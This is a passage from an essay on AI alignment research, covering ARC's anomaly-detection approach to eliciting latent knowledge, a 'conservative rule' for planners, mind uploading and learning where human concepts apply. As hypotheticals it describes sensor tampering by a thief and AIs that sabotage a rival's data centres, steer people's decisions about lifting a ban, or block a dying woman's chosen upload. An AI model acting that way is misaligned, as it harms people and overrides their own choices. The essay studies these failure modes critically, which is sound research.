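The abduction is a crime whether or not the program is Ruth, but the police would also have to decide what to do with the program. If it is Ruth, they have found a kidnapping victim, and deleting it would kill her. If it isn't, Ruth is dead, and the program may be somebody else who needs their protection. Even with a complete history of what the intruder did, the police would not know whether the program is Ruth.

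Even in the first case, Ruth may not have given informed consent. She signed because she expected to wake up in the computer. If a destructive scan kills people, she agreed because of a false belief about what it would do to her, and doctors would not normally call that informed consent. An AI could truthfully report that she read every page and that nobody pressured her, but her family still could not tell from this whether she knew what she was agreeing to.

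Tracing the program's history further back, as with the strawberry, would not settle whether it is Ruth. The program came from a scan of a brain that was certainly Ruth's, but a portrait of Ruth also has a history that leads back to her. The strawberry's history is reassuring because every step is ordinary growth, which everyone accepts as a way for one strawberry plant to produce another. The scan is a new kind of step, and people disagree about whether a person can survive it.

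### What counts as the normal reason?

By 2022, questions about causal history had become the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with many cases in which a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal computations lead it to forecast that the diamond will appear. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

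ARC suggests that "not stealing the diamond" could simply mean that the diamond continues to appear on camera for the normal reason. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms stay in a stable arrangement despite small disturbances. A thief who replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy would fail this test. The theft is a very large disturbance, and the arrangement stays the same only because the thief engineered it to.

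The normal reason for what Ruth says is harder to identify. When she tells a story about her childhood, we could explain what she says by her memories or by the activity of neurons in a living brain. Both explanations hold for everyone who has lived so far, but only the one about memories would hold for an upload.

Ramana Kumar raised a related problem in the comments on the article: an explanation of the predictor's forecasts might still hold in a new case after the diamond had gone, perhaps because it relied on an alien concept that people would not accept as "diamond". Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2022), doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example. He added that the method is meant to be cautious. It raises the alarm if any explanation that covers the familiar cases fails on the new one, even if another explanation covers both.

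By that standard, an upload would probably raise the alarm, because an explanation based on living brains covers everybody so far but not the upload. Ruth's family already knew that her mind was now running in an unprecedented way, so they would learn nothing new from the alarm.

### When unusual histories become normal

Flagging unusual histories is useful as long as such histories usually mean that someone is hiding something. But if surgeons routinely grew kidneys from their patients' own cells and factories made milk without cows, a healthy patient or a glass of milk could have a history that nobody in 2021 would have called normal, without anything being wrong. IVF is an earlier example. Every child born before the first "test-tube baby" in 1978 had been conceived inside a woman's body, so a test based on those births would have flagged her and the millions of children born through IVF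 since.

ARC describes the same problem in the vault example. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, it was safe because everyone left it alone. When a thief comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the test may flag this defence as readily as it would flag a tampered camera.

The commenter Vaniver thought most important tasks would be like this. For example, nobody could check that a new drug cures a cancer for the normal reason, because no drug has cured that cancer before. paulfchristiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. This is sensible, but someone then has to choose which part of the history must stay the same.

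ARC hopes that an AI could find that part by comparing several sensors. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate measures its weight. If everyone leaves the diamond alone, or if the AI defends it, both readings look right because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings look right because of the tampering. An AI that checked whether the two readings had their usual common cause might therefore accept the new defence and still reject the tampering. ARC called this plausible but mostly set it aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

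The comparison would work well for a patient with a grown kidney. Her pulse, healthy colour and conversation still have one living body as their common cause, whoever made the kidney. The upload's voice, memories and jokes also have a common cause, the running program. But until now the common cause of Ruth's voice, memories and jokes has been both a living brain and a mind, and more sensors would not show which of the two the AI should look for.

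The overseers could instead count a history as normal if it is common enough. In ARC's proposal, the overseers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases with bad histories, such as tampering. Any set of explanations that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The overseers flag a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

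Suppose ε is 1% and the training data consist of healthy transplant patients.

| Kidneys in the training data | Explained without the new patient's type of kidney | New patient with a grown kidney |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% donated, 0.1% grown | 99.9% | Alarm |
| 70% donated, 30% grown by one method | 70% | No alarm |
| 70% donated, 30% grown by 60 equally common methods | 99.5% | Alarm |

The last row assumes that each method counts as a separate explanation in the test, so the overseers could leave out any one of them and still account for more than 99% of the patients. ARC gives a similar example with a billion equally common mechanisms. It regards such false alarms as mild and manageable, but considers the alarm in the first row, about something new, much more serious.

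The calculation would be the same for any other history. If 30% of the happy people in the training footage were actors, a new actor would not raise the alarm either. ARC's proposal therefore requires overseers to keep bad histories in the data below ε. To do this, they must decide that acting is a bad history and growing a kidney is not. The kidney case is easy, because the patient can say whether she is glad to have it.

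For uploads, they would have to decide whether footage of a contented upload belongs with the footage of people who are safe. A truthful history could help them exclude imitations and victims of abduction, but it would not settle whether Ruth had survived the scan she asked for. If they avoided the decision by leaving every upload out of the data, the AI would treat Ruth's upload like a tampered camera, even if she had survived.

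## Can every unclear case be treated as a failure?

An AI that treats Ruth's upload like a tampered camera may be wrong about Ruth. Christiano and colleagues argue in four steps that people could accept such an error, because nobody would need to ask whether an upload is alive while the world was still going well.

1. In a good near future, people are recognisably alive and well, and they have time to work out what they want next.
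2. In such a future, anyone who knew the facts could say whether people were alive and well.
3. If someone could know all the facts and still be unsure, the future is therefore not a good one, and "something has already gone wrong".
4. An AI only has to stay out of such futures, so it does not need correct answers to questions about them.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so a critic has to reject one of those or deny that staying out is enough.

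In ordinary life, we can often avoid unclear cases instead of judging them. A cook whose guest is allergic to nuts doesn't have to decide whether a coconut is a nut, because he can serve rice. Similarly, an AI could keep people safe without a complete theory of what counts as a person if it can find plans in which the question never comes up.

The word "near" matters in step 1 because people a thousand years from now may live in ways that no present word describes, and Christiano and colleagues do not want an AI to prevent that. They ask a person to judge only what happens to her over the next day or so, and leave questions about later events to the people living then.

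### Choosing between two plans

The conservative rule turns this argument into instructions for a planner. The predictor forecasts where each plan could lead. For each possible outcome, the reporter answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the question of whether people are safe. The planner then adds up the probabilities of each plan's "yes" outcomes and picks the plan with the highest total, so an unclear outcome adds nothing to a plan's total, just like a clearly bad one.

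Suppose the AI has to choose between two plans.

| Plan | Clearly good | Unclear | Clearly bad | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Plan B has a 0.59 probability of leading to an unclear future, meaning one that would puzzle even someone who knew everything about it, such as a future in which most people are uploads. "Unclear" here does not mean that the AI is unsure what will happen.

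The AI picks plan A, although A is twenty times as likely as B to end in a clear disaster. Whether this is a mistake depends on the unclear futures. Let *q* be the share of them that are in fact good, by whatever standard people would accept after thinking it through. Plan B then has a good outcome with probability 0.40 + 0.59*q*, which is greater than 0.80 if

*q* > 0.40/0.59 ≈ 0.68.

So B is the better plan if more than about 68% of its unclear outcomes are good, assuming the rest are as bad as the clear disasters. If the rest are only half as bad, the threshold falls to about 36%.

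The rule is attractive because the planner never has to estimate *q*. Estimating it would require the AI to judge the futures that narrow elicitation is supposed to avoid judging. But a planner that gives unclear outcomes no credit behaves exactly as if it were certain that *q* was zero.

The rule would do no harm if the AI could find a third plan that was clearly good with probability 0.995. Plan B cannot do better than 0.99 even if all its unclear outcomes are good, so the third plan would beat both A and B whatever *q* was. Christiano and colleagues count on plans like this being available. One assumption they call critical is that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy without much difficulty, even while it gathers resources and keeps options open for them. If they are right, choices like the one between A and B will be rare.

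### People who want to change

Ruth's case is hard for the rule even if nobody threatens her, because she wants the upload. If she refuses it, she will soon be clearly dead. If she accepts, her status will be unclear. Both outcomes score zero, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer either. But if she has a 2% chance of recovering after refusing, then refusing scores 0.02, accepting still scores zero, and the AI will try to keep her from uploading. Ruth would agree only if she thought the upload almost worthless.

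The best reply is that people can wait. If healthy people put off uploading for ten years and then decide that uploads survive, most of them can still do it, whereas nobody can bring them back if they all upload now and later decide that uploads do not survive. Christiano and colleagues say they would accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for people to work out what is good, and meanwhile do "the basics" by present moral standards.

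Waiting is a good policy for healthy people, but it may not be for people who are dying. To illustrate, we can compare three policies over a decade in a town of 1,000 people where ten die each year.

| Policy for ten years | Deaths if uploads survive | Deaths if uploads do not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Upload everyone now | 0 | 1,000 |
| Upload only people about to die | 0 | 100 |
| Upload nobody | 100 | 100 |

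Uploading everyone is reckless, but uploading only the dying is never worse than uploading nobody, and it saves 100 people if uploads survive. An AI following the conservative rule counts 100 failures whether it uploads the dying or nobody, so the rule gives it no reason to upload them.

The table leaves out some reasons for caution. Relatives or hospitals might press patients to accept a scan too early, and an upload that was not Ruth might still be somebody with needs of her own. If Parfit was right, there may also be no fact about which column the town is in, and its people would have to decide how much they care about the kind of continuity an upload provides. But these are reasons to think about uploads, and the rule was meant to make such thinking unnecessary.

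Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person who is about to die might delegate to somebody else instead of to her own future self. This would ensure that someone Ruth trusts went on making decisions, but it would not keep Ruth alive. Freezing her brain until people knew more might, but the planner would count a frozen brain as unclear too.

Enhancement is easier to postpone, because hardly anyone will die without a better memory. The AI could also allow treatments that wear off, because the woman will clearly be herself again next month. But she might refuse to let the treatment wear off. The AI would then have to either overrule an intelligent adult who knows what she wants or accept a change that it had allowed only because it was temporary.

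### Unclear cases that already exist

Step 2 is false if we take it literally. Hospitals today care for patients with severe brain injuries who open their eyes but never respond, and people disagree about whether some of them are still there in any sense that matters. Doctors and families have disagreed about brain death for decades. No AI caused these cases, and they do not show that the world as a whole has gone wrong.

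Christiano and colleagues' claim also covers whether people are healthy and happy, not just whether they are alive. "Healthy" and "happy" are vague even in ordinary life. A man with a stiff back who is getting over a divorce is not clearly healthy or ill, or clearly happy or miserable. They presumably mean that it should be obvious whether people are broadly all right, which it usually is.

If success requires every person in a country to be clearly alive and well, every available plan will fail, and the AI will have no reason to prefer a good plan to a terrible one. A defender can say that something has gone wrong for the patient with the brain injury, since she was in an accident, and an AI that kept people safe would prevent many such accidents. This is a fair answer for one patient, but a planner cannot use it to score a whole country.

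The planner could count people instead. Suppose that 990 people in a town of 1,000 are clearly alive and well and ten have severe brain injuries. If the planner maximises the number who are clearly well, it scores 990 whether it cares for the ten or abandons them. If it maximises the share of living people who are clearly well, letting the ten die raises its score from 99% to 100%.

A better amendment would exempt the kinds of unclear case that people already know how to handle. Doctors and families have customs and laws for treating patients with brain injuries, even though they disagree about how to understand the patients' condition. An AI doing the basics by present moral standards would feed these patients, treat their infections and respect their families' wishes. It would apply the conservative rule only to new kinds of unclear case, or to a sudden increase in the old ones.

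This answers most of the objection, but it also changes the argument. Unclear cases no longer count as failures just for being unclear. Their acceptability instead depends on whether people have got used to them, and people could get used to uploads too.

### Rivals who do not wait

An AI can keep its own users away from uploading, but it may not be able to stop everyone else. If another company uploads millions of people, every future the AI can reach may include people whose status is unclear.

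The rule could then make an AI dangerous. Suppose the AI can negotiate safeguards with the company, which would lead to a peaceful world with millions of contented uploads. It could instead sabotage the company's data centres, with a 3% chance of preventing the uploads and a 97% chance of starting a war. If the AI requires everyone to be clearly safe, negotiation scores zero and sabotage scores 0.03. It will choose sabotage, because it counts unclear outcomes as failures and so values the peaceful world no more than a war.

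Designers could avoid this by applying the rule only to the people the AI works for. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that acts for one person or a group, and its users could stay clearly alive while strangers uploaded themselves. They also suggest that an AI could guard against an unfamiliar change by isolating people from it, or by agreeing with other AIs to change things slowly. Negotiation would then score well. But the millions of uploads would matter to the AI only as far as its users cared about them, which is a large omission if the uploads are people.

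Even then, the users would have to stay competitive. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that biological human labour will eventually be "wildly uncompetitive" once AI can do everything people do. This need not matter if people have AIs to work for them. Paul Christiano calls the hope that such AIs could compete "strategy-stealing". In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one and gain about as much influence. People could then live ordinary lives until they knew what they wanted to use that influence for.

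A group following the conservative rule needs breathable air, farmland and time for people to adapt, and its rivals don't. How much this disadvantage matters depends on whether it reduces the group's resources once or continually slows its growth. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources. If the cautious group loses 1% of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps 49.7% of the total permanently. If it grows by 9% a year and its rival by 10%, its share falls to about 29% after a century and 1% after five centuries.

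Christiano hoped that the loss would happen only once. He argued that if people care less about the distant future than unaligned AIs do, this may give those AIs a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works. The commenter Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Carlsmith worries more generally that, even if people knew how to make AIs do what they want, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may be a handicap against "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. The conservative rule would be such a handicap if keeping people recognisably human continued to slow growth.

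Wei Dai also saw a tension between respecting users' short-term wishes and competing over the long term. People make mistakes and cannot follow complicated strategies, so an AI that defers to them may lose to one that does not. paulfchristiano answered that he had in mind something more like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits, rather than narrow instructions such as starting a car company.

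This answer makes strategy-stealing more plausible, but it relies on one of the concepts that break down. A company that could compete with unaligned AIs would probably be too complicated for its owner to check. Like the minister who approves every proposal, she would have only doubtful control, which would count as a failure under the conservative rule. Christiano acknowledged in the same discussion that users cannot tell whether they are in control, and said he meant what they would prefer on reflection. That may be the right standard, but an AI applying it would have to consider some questions without plain answers.

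An AI could try to satisfy the rule by keeping its owner's company small and simple enough for her to understand. She would clearly be in control, but the company would probably lose to its rivals. Christiano and colleagues say the main priority is to keep people who take the conservative approach competitive so they do not become irrelevant. The rule, however, does not let an AI accept slightly less clarity in exchange for much more influence.

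### How clear is clear enough?

The planner also needs to know where clear cases end. Nearly everyone would say that Chalmers's Dave is still alive after surgeons have replaced the first 1% of his brain. Many people would be unsure once the surgeons have replaced all of it and moved the processing to a computer, but it is hard to name the month in which his case became unclear.

One could reply that nobody needs to find the exact month. If the AI stops the surgeons at 5%, it may forbid some harmless operations, but it will not let Dave reach a doubtful state. The 5% limit is somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and drivers are safer with them than without. This reply assumes that a reporter can recognise unclear cases well enough to apply such a margin.

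The margin works only if the AI measures change from a fixed starting point. If it compares Dave with the man he was yesterday, each change will be too small to make it intervene, whereas comparing him with the man he was before the first operation will lead it to stop the surgeons in the fifth month. But a fixed starting point works poorly for ordinary life. A woman of seventy differs from the girl she was at seven far more than Dave differs from his former self after five months, and nobody thinks her growing up called for intervention.

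It is also unclear whose uncertainty counts. A firm animalist has no doubt that Ruth's upload is not Ruth, while someone who firmly holds the psychological view may have no doubt that it is. An AI that asked only one of them would get a confident answer that the other rejects. For the rule to exclude uploads, "unclear" has to cover disagreement between well-informed people as well as one person's doubt.

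The designers must then decide how much agreement to require. If everyone has to agree, one man who believes that people with pacemakers are no longer fully alive is enough to make every cardiac ward count as a failure. If 95% is enough, the AI can ignore him, but it can also ignore a religious minority's view of brain death. Designers can easily pick a number, just as they could pick a height that counts as tall, but this number may decide whose beliefs about death the AI respects.

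The users also want money, medicine and protection from rivals, so wherever they draw the line, a powerful AI will look for plans that provide these and only just count as clear. A plan chosen at random would seldom fall so close to the line, but a plan found by this kind of search may do so every time. A wide margin helps, but it also forbids more futures that people would have liked.

### Is a ban a judgment?

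Suppose one team of AI designers believes that an upload is a recording of a dead person. A second team has no opinion and tells its AI to follow the conservative rule. Both AIs give an upload a score of zero, so if they agree about everything else, they will choose the same plans. Ruth, who wanted to be uploaded, would then be no better off with the second team's AI.

The second team could fairly answer that it has taken a precaution without reaching a verdict. Someone who isn't sure whether a mushroom is poisonous can leave it on the ground without claiming to know. Similarly, the judge who issued a temporary injunction in the Texas case did not have to decide whether a girl with a heartbeat and no brain function would be dead. While the dispute continued, he stopped something that might be impossible to undo.

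But leaving the mushroom is sensible because there is other food. A starving person would have to weigh how likely it was to be poisonous against how long she could last without it. Likewise, before a court temporarily stops something, it normally considers what harm the delay would do. The designers of a cautious AI have to make the same comparison, which requires some view of how valuable an uploaded life might be.

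This is a smaller question than whether Ruth's upload is Ruth. The designers might agree that a ten-year delay was worthwhile even if they disagreed about personal identity. One might expect uploading to kill people, while another thought it safe but wanted time to stop companies from exploiting uploads. So the rule lets an AI avoid settling what "alive" means, but the designers still have to decide how to treat beings that may or may not count as alive.

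### A rule for now or for good

Christiano and colleagues need the rule only until wiser people can take over the judging. A permanent rule would limit everyone to the ways of life that were familiar when the designers wrote it. The five objections are not equally strong against both versions.

| Objection | Against a temporary rule | Against a permanent rule |
|---|---|---|
| People may want to upload or enhance themselves | Survives for those who would die waiting | Survives for everyone who wants to change |
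| Unclear cases already exist | Mostly answered by continuing present care | Returns whenever medicine creates a new kind of case |
| Rivals may not wait | Survives, and is worse the longer people wait | Survives, and may eventually leave cautious people with almost no influence |
| The line is itself unclear | Manageable with a wide margin | Survives, because small changes add up over generations |
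| A ban is a judgment | Reduced to a judgment about the cost of delay | Survives in full |

A permanent rule is therefore hard to justify. It would have the AI reject every unfamiliar way of living, however much the people in it valued their lives, because people in one century lacked a word for it. The temporary rule is much easier to defend, especially for healthy people with no dangerous rivals. It is harder to defend for dying people, who will not live until the delay ends, and for people facing competition, who may not have the time they need.

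Designers also cannot make the rule temporary simply by adding an expiry date to an AI that otherwise maximises clear successes. Suppose the AI predicts that people will lift the ban on uploading in 2060 and that most of them will then upload. If it still counts those uploads as failures, it has a strong reason to stop people from lifting the ban. If it counts any future in which people lift the ban as a success, it has a reason to talk them into lifting it early. The designers would need the AI to accept people's later decision without trying to influence it, which is part of the problem of deferring to later people.

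People would also need a way to learn what they think of uploads before deciding. Doctors and families worked out how to treat patients on ventilators by caring for them, but a society that had never met an upload would have only arguments and forecasts. A small trial with dying volunteers might teach people more, and the volunteers would give up little by taking part. Under the conservative rule, though, an AI would count every volunteer as a failure, so the designers would have to make an exception for the trial before they knew whether the volunteers would survive it.

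## Could an AI learn where human concepts stop applying?

A planner can follow the conservative rule only if its reporter outputs "unclear" in the right cases. Nobody can list those cases in advance, so designers might hope that an AI could use examples to learn where a word such as "alive" applies, where it does not, and where its application is unclear.

Robert Miles, best known for his AI safety videos, doubts that value-free examples could teach an AI where human concepts stop applying. One attraction of ELK is that the AI only has to learn human concepts, which looks easier than learning human values. People would train it on questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and never on questions such as "Should we carry out this plan?" They would then judge the plan themselves, using the AI's truthful answers and their own values.

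Miles claims that such a dataset cannot determine how to extend the concepts to situations very different from those it contains. When people meet something new enough, they change their concepts, and how they do so depends partly on their values. The designers deliberately left values out of the dataset, so an AI could learn exactly what people mean by a word today and still be unable to predict how they would extend it to such situations.

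Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher who discussed the claim with Miles, gives an everyday example. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. Everyone knew the facts, but the organisers still had to decide how to treat this pilot. The pilot's experience would matter most to someone worried about accidents, and the licence to someone worried about the law.

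The claim is only about distant cases. Orbit was new to people, but nobody had to consult their values to decide that an astronaut there was alive. A value-free dataset may also reveal something about people's values, because people choose which questions to ask and which things to group under one word. But this might not settle much, because, as the five features of being alive show, people with different values could agree about everyone they had met.

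### A reporter that retrains on its own answers

In 2022 Flint, Adam Shimi and Miles tried to prove this claim. They supposed that a method of the kind ELK needs existed, and asked what else it could do.

The method starts with a predictor and an "easy set" of cases that people can label correctly. From these it produces a reporter that meets two conditions:

- The reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may say "no" when the true answer is "yes".
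- It says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

The method could meet the safety condition by memorising the labelled cases and returning "no" for everything else, but then it wouldn't handle new cases, and guessing at those would break the safety condition.

In one example, people want to know whether essays in Hungarian are about astrology. The predictor translates the essays into English, and the easy set contains essays written in a child's vocabulary. Harder essays may discuss astrology without using the word, but the predictor may have to work out what an essay is about to translate it well. The reporter looks for that information in the predictor's internal computations.

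The argument then goes as follows.

1. People label the easy essays, and the method produces a reporter.
2. The reporter says "yes" to at least one harder essay. Since it never says "yes" wrongly, that essay really is about astrology.
3. Researchers can therefore add the essay to the labelled set as safely as if a person had labelled it.
4. They apply the method to the larger set, and the new reporter must say "yes" to at least one more essay.
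5. They repeat this until no essays about astrology remain outside the set.

If there are finitely many essays, the process must end. Every essay about astrology would then get a "yes" from at least one reporter, and "no" would be the right answer for the rest. Together, the reporters would classify every essay correctly, even though people had labelled only the easy ones.

Flint, Shimi and Miles do not recommend this. They think the result is too good to be true, so something must be wrong with the assumption that such a method exists. The problem is easier to see with the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" than with Hungarian essays, where the result may sound merely ambitious. If the method worked, the reporters would eventually reach situations so strange that people would have to revise their idea of a diamond before they could answer. The reporters would extend the concept correctly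 before people did, even though nobody had told them why anyone wanted a diamond.

A more modest method could stop before it reaches such situations, but the AI would then have to recognise when people's concepts were no longer good enough to describe what was happening. Flint and his co-authors think this also requires knowing what people value, since people have most reason to change a concept when it stops serving their goals. They conclude that a useful reporter must either know when to stop or extend human concepts without limit, and that it could not learn either from a narrow set of value-free answers.

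They admit that they have not proved this. Even a proof would not rule out machine learning in general, or the study of a network's internal workings. Researchers could still examine a network piece by piece, work out what it had learned, and decide for themselves how to revise their concepts.

### Where the argument is weakest

One commenter objected that the true concept may not give an answer in every case. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is still in the vault. A reporter could recognise the easy cases, answer some of the hard cases that have clear answers, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner could then avoid those, as the conservative rule requires.

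Another commenter pointed out that Flint and his co-authors had changed what they meant by "all cases". They first considered only cases in which the question has an objective answer. Later they found it astonishing that the reporters could handle every case, because some cases would force people to rethink their concepts. But those cases should not have been in the collection. Without them, the reporters only have to find answers that already exist, which is impressive but much less mysterious.

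This criticism of the argument seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Someone can exclude ambiguous essays from a definition by writing a sentence, but a reporter examining a real plan has to recognise the ambiguous outcomes itself. The commenter who suggested the answer "ambiguous" acknowledged that there might be no general test for ambiguity.

Several people objected that retraining cannot create information. Suppose an AI considers two rules for "alive" and gives each a probability of ½. The body rule requires a living body, and the mind rule requires only a continuing mind. The AI then sees correct labels for 1,000 ordinary people. Both rules predict every label, so by Bayes' theorem each probability stays at ½.

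Now the AI considers Ruth's upload, guesses "alive", and adds this guess to its data as though a person had supplied it. The body rule contradicts that label, so the AI becomes certain of the mind rule. If it had guessed "dead", it would have become equally certain of the body rule. Either way, it would have learned nothing about uploads. An AI that treated the label as its own guess would leave the probability of each rule at ½.

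Flint agreed that retraining cannot do better than the best possible inference from the original data. But he replied that nobody knows how much information those data contain, and that many rounds of training might only be a slow way of extracting it. Students of geometry similarly use one theorem to prove the next, even though the axioms already implied both. One commenter expected a solution to ELK to work like this, extending a concept to everything that followed from the examples under fairly weak assumptions, but no further.

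There is also a mathematical gap, because a process can handle new cases forever without ever handling all of them. Suppose the first reporter can classify simple Hungarian essays of up to 100,000 characters. In each round, researchers improve it with the same trick, which is to delete a blank space from the end of an essay and try again. Each round lets the reporter handle essays one character longer, but only if the extra characters are spaces at the end. Even after infinitely many rounds, it has only learned to ignore those spaces. Flint and his co-authors assumed that researchers could always find a predictor whose computations would help with the next case, and they acknowledged that they had not shown that the process would reach its end.

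Small errors would also build up. One commenter imagined a vault with 20 switches, which have about a million (2²⁰) possible settings, half of them safe. If each round of training adds one setting and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a mistake, the chance of getting through the half-million rounds without a mistake is less than 1 in 10²²². Flint suggested training several reporters on different sensors and accepting a "yes" only if they all agree. This helps if they make different mistakes, but they may all make the same one.

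These replies suggest that the assumption that progress is guaranteed is the weakest. A reporter might handle many new cases and then get stuck at uploads, because nothing in its data favours either the body rule or the mind rule. Getting stuck would be harmless if the reporter then output "unclear", so its designers need to know whether it would.

### The mirror-image dog

Flint argued that stopping in the right place is hard even in a simple case. In Flint's example, one of a robot surgeon's plans for operating on a dog would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly. But many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and a mirror-image dog could not digest any food now on Earth, so it would starve within days. If its owner had never heard of these two forms, she could not learn why it died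 even from an autopsy, because all the organs would look healthy.

The AI will have seen healthy dogs in many positions, so it can learn that moving or turning a dog does no harm. Mirroring is another simple geometrical change, and the examples do not show that, unlike moving or turning, it harms the dog. But if someone mirrors the diamond in the vault, its owner has no reason to care. An AI therefore cannot learn one rule about mirroring that suits both dogs and diamonds. Flint thinks the AI has to know what people value in each.

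But the facts explain much of the difference. A diamond's crystal pattern is the same as its mirror image, so the diamond would behave as before, whereas the dog would not. An AI that understood chemistry could predict this without knowing anything about the owner. A truthful reporter would also correctly answer a narrow question like "Will the dog be able to eat?" But the owner might only think to ask whether the dog was healthy.

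The AI still has to choose which facts to mention. Mirroring also moves the dog's heart to the other side of its chest and reverses the pattern of its coat. Nearly every owner would care more about starvation than about the coat, and an AI could learn this from what people have written about dogs. The AI therefore needs some knowledge of what people value, but people agree about this and it is easy to find.

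The case is harder if a factory produces mirror-image food. The dog then eats well, runs about and will probably live as long as any other dog, but it will depend on the factory for the rest of its life. A vet who examines its body might call it healthy, while an owner who worries that the factory will close might not. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to call the dog healthy. An upload that feels well but depends on a company's computers would be a similar case.

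An AI could try to avoid such questions by declining to classify any case that differs too much from its examples, as many machine learning systems already try to do. In the paragliding example, if every pilot in the AI's data had either both a licence and experience or neither, the AI could detect that the two features always went together and decline to classify the visitor who had only one.

This is a promising idea, but almost every new case combines features in a new way. If all the beginners in the data happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, a beginner called Tom would also be unprecedented. An AI that stopped for him would be useless, so it needs some idea of which features matter. The commenter who gave this example thought an AI might be able to learn this if some concepts are more natural than others, and noted that image generators can produce new faces without producing non-faces.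 Another commenter replied that a model that draws faces well may still be bad at recognising them, and may accept pictures that look nothing like a face.

The five features of being alive can be combined in 32 ways. An AI that had seen only two of these combinations, the walker and the buried man, could decline to judge the other 30. It would then never mistakenly call an upload alive, but it would also decline to say whether a polio patient talking to it from an iron lung was alive.

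### Translating between two models of the world

The AI may also change how it describes the world after its designers have given it a goal, and the goal may not refer to anything in the new description. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), when researchers mostly expected to write such goals by hand. For example, an AI might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms for the goal to refer to.

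Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensor input, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the room itself, and an AI with such a goal could manipulate its sensors. The SmartVault's owner has the same reason not to reward footage of a diamond.

He suggests translating the goal instead. Let *O*₀ be the old model and *O*₁ the new one, and let *U* give the value of each state in *O*₀. If a function φ translates states of *O*₁ into states of *O*₀, the AI can value a new state *s* by translating it first:

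value of *s* = *U*(φ(*s*)).

A new state may not correspond to exactly one old state, so φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state, and the AI averages the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc's program searches for translations that let each model reproduce the other's behavior as closely as possible. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. It then compares this result with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings.

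In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program matches the squares as follows. The last column is an added illustration, in which the robot's original goal was to stand on the third square.

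| Square in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Value if the goal was square 4 | Value if the goal was square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the robot goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the goal in the last column, it goes to square 4, but whether that is correct depends on why the designer chose square 3. In the old model, square 3 was one step from the right end and two from the left. If she wanted the robot next to a charger at the right end, square 4 is correct. If she wanted it two steps from a door at the left end, it should stand on square 3. Neither model contains her reason, so this small example supports Miles's claim.

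De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of most squares, but the middle square of the five has only about a 28% chance of coming back as itself. The old model had no middle square, so the translation loses most of the information about it.

An upload might be like the middle square. Suppose the old model contains only living people, worth 1, and dead people, worth 0, and the program matches an upload to each with a probability of ½. The AI would value the upload at 0.5, the same as an ordinary patient with an even chance of dying. But the patient will either live or die, whereas the upload's 0.5 would only measure how well one model can imitate the other, not how much anyone cared about the upload. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the AI also cannot conclude that an upload has no counterpart in the old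 model.

De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. He also suggested giving an AI a single model in which people have assigned values to only some of the states, and having it generalise to the others, but he left open how it could do this.

### Keeping several extensions open

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, calls the breakdown of a familiar concept in a new setting "model splintering", and the task of extending the concept as people would want "concept extrapolation". An ordinary classifier learns one rule that fits its examples. Armstrong proposed that an AI should instead look for several rules that fit equally well, find new cases on which they disagree, and then ask people about those cases or act cautiously.

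His Happy Faces test shows the idea on a small scale. The labelled pictures show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" printed on the image, and people who are not smiling with "SAD". A classifier that labels them all correctly may have learned to recognise expressions or to read the words. It also receives unlabelled pictures in which the expression and the word do not match, and uses them to tell the two rules apart.

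| Picture | Rule based on the face | Rule based on the word |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | Happy | Sad |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Sad | Happy |

Once the AI has found both rules, a person can choose between them by labelling one mismatched picture. An AI that kept only one rule might never detect that a choice was needed.

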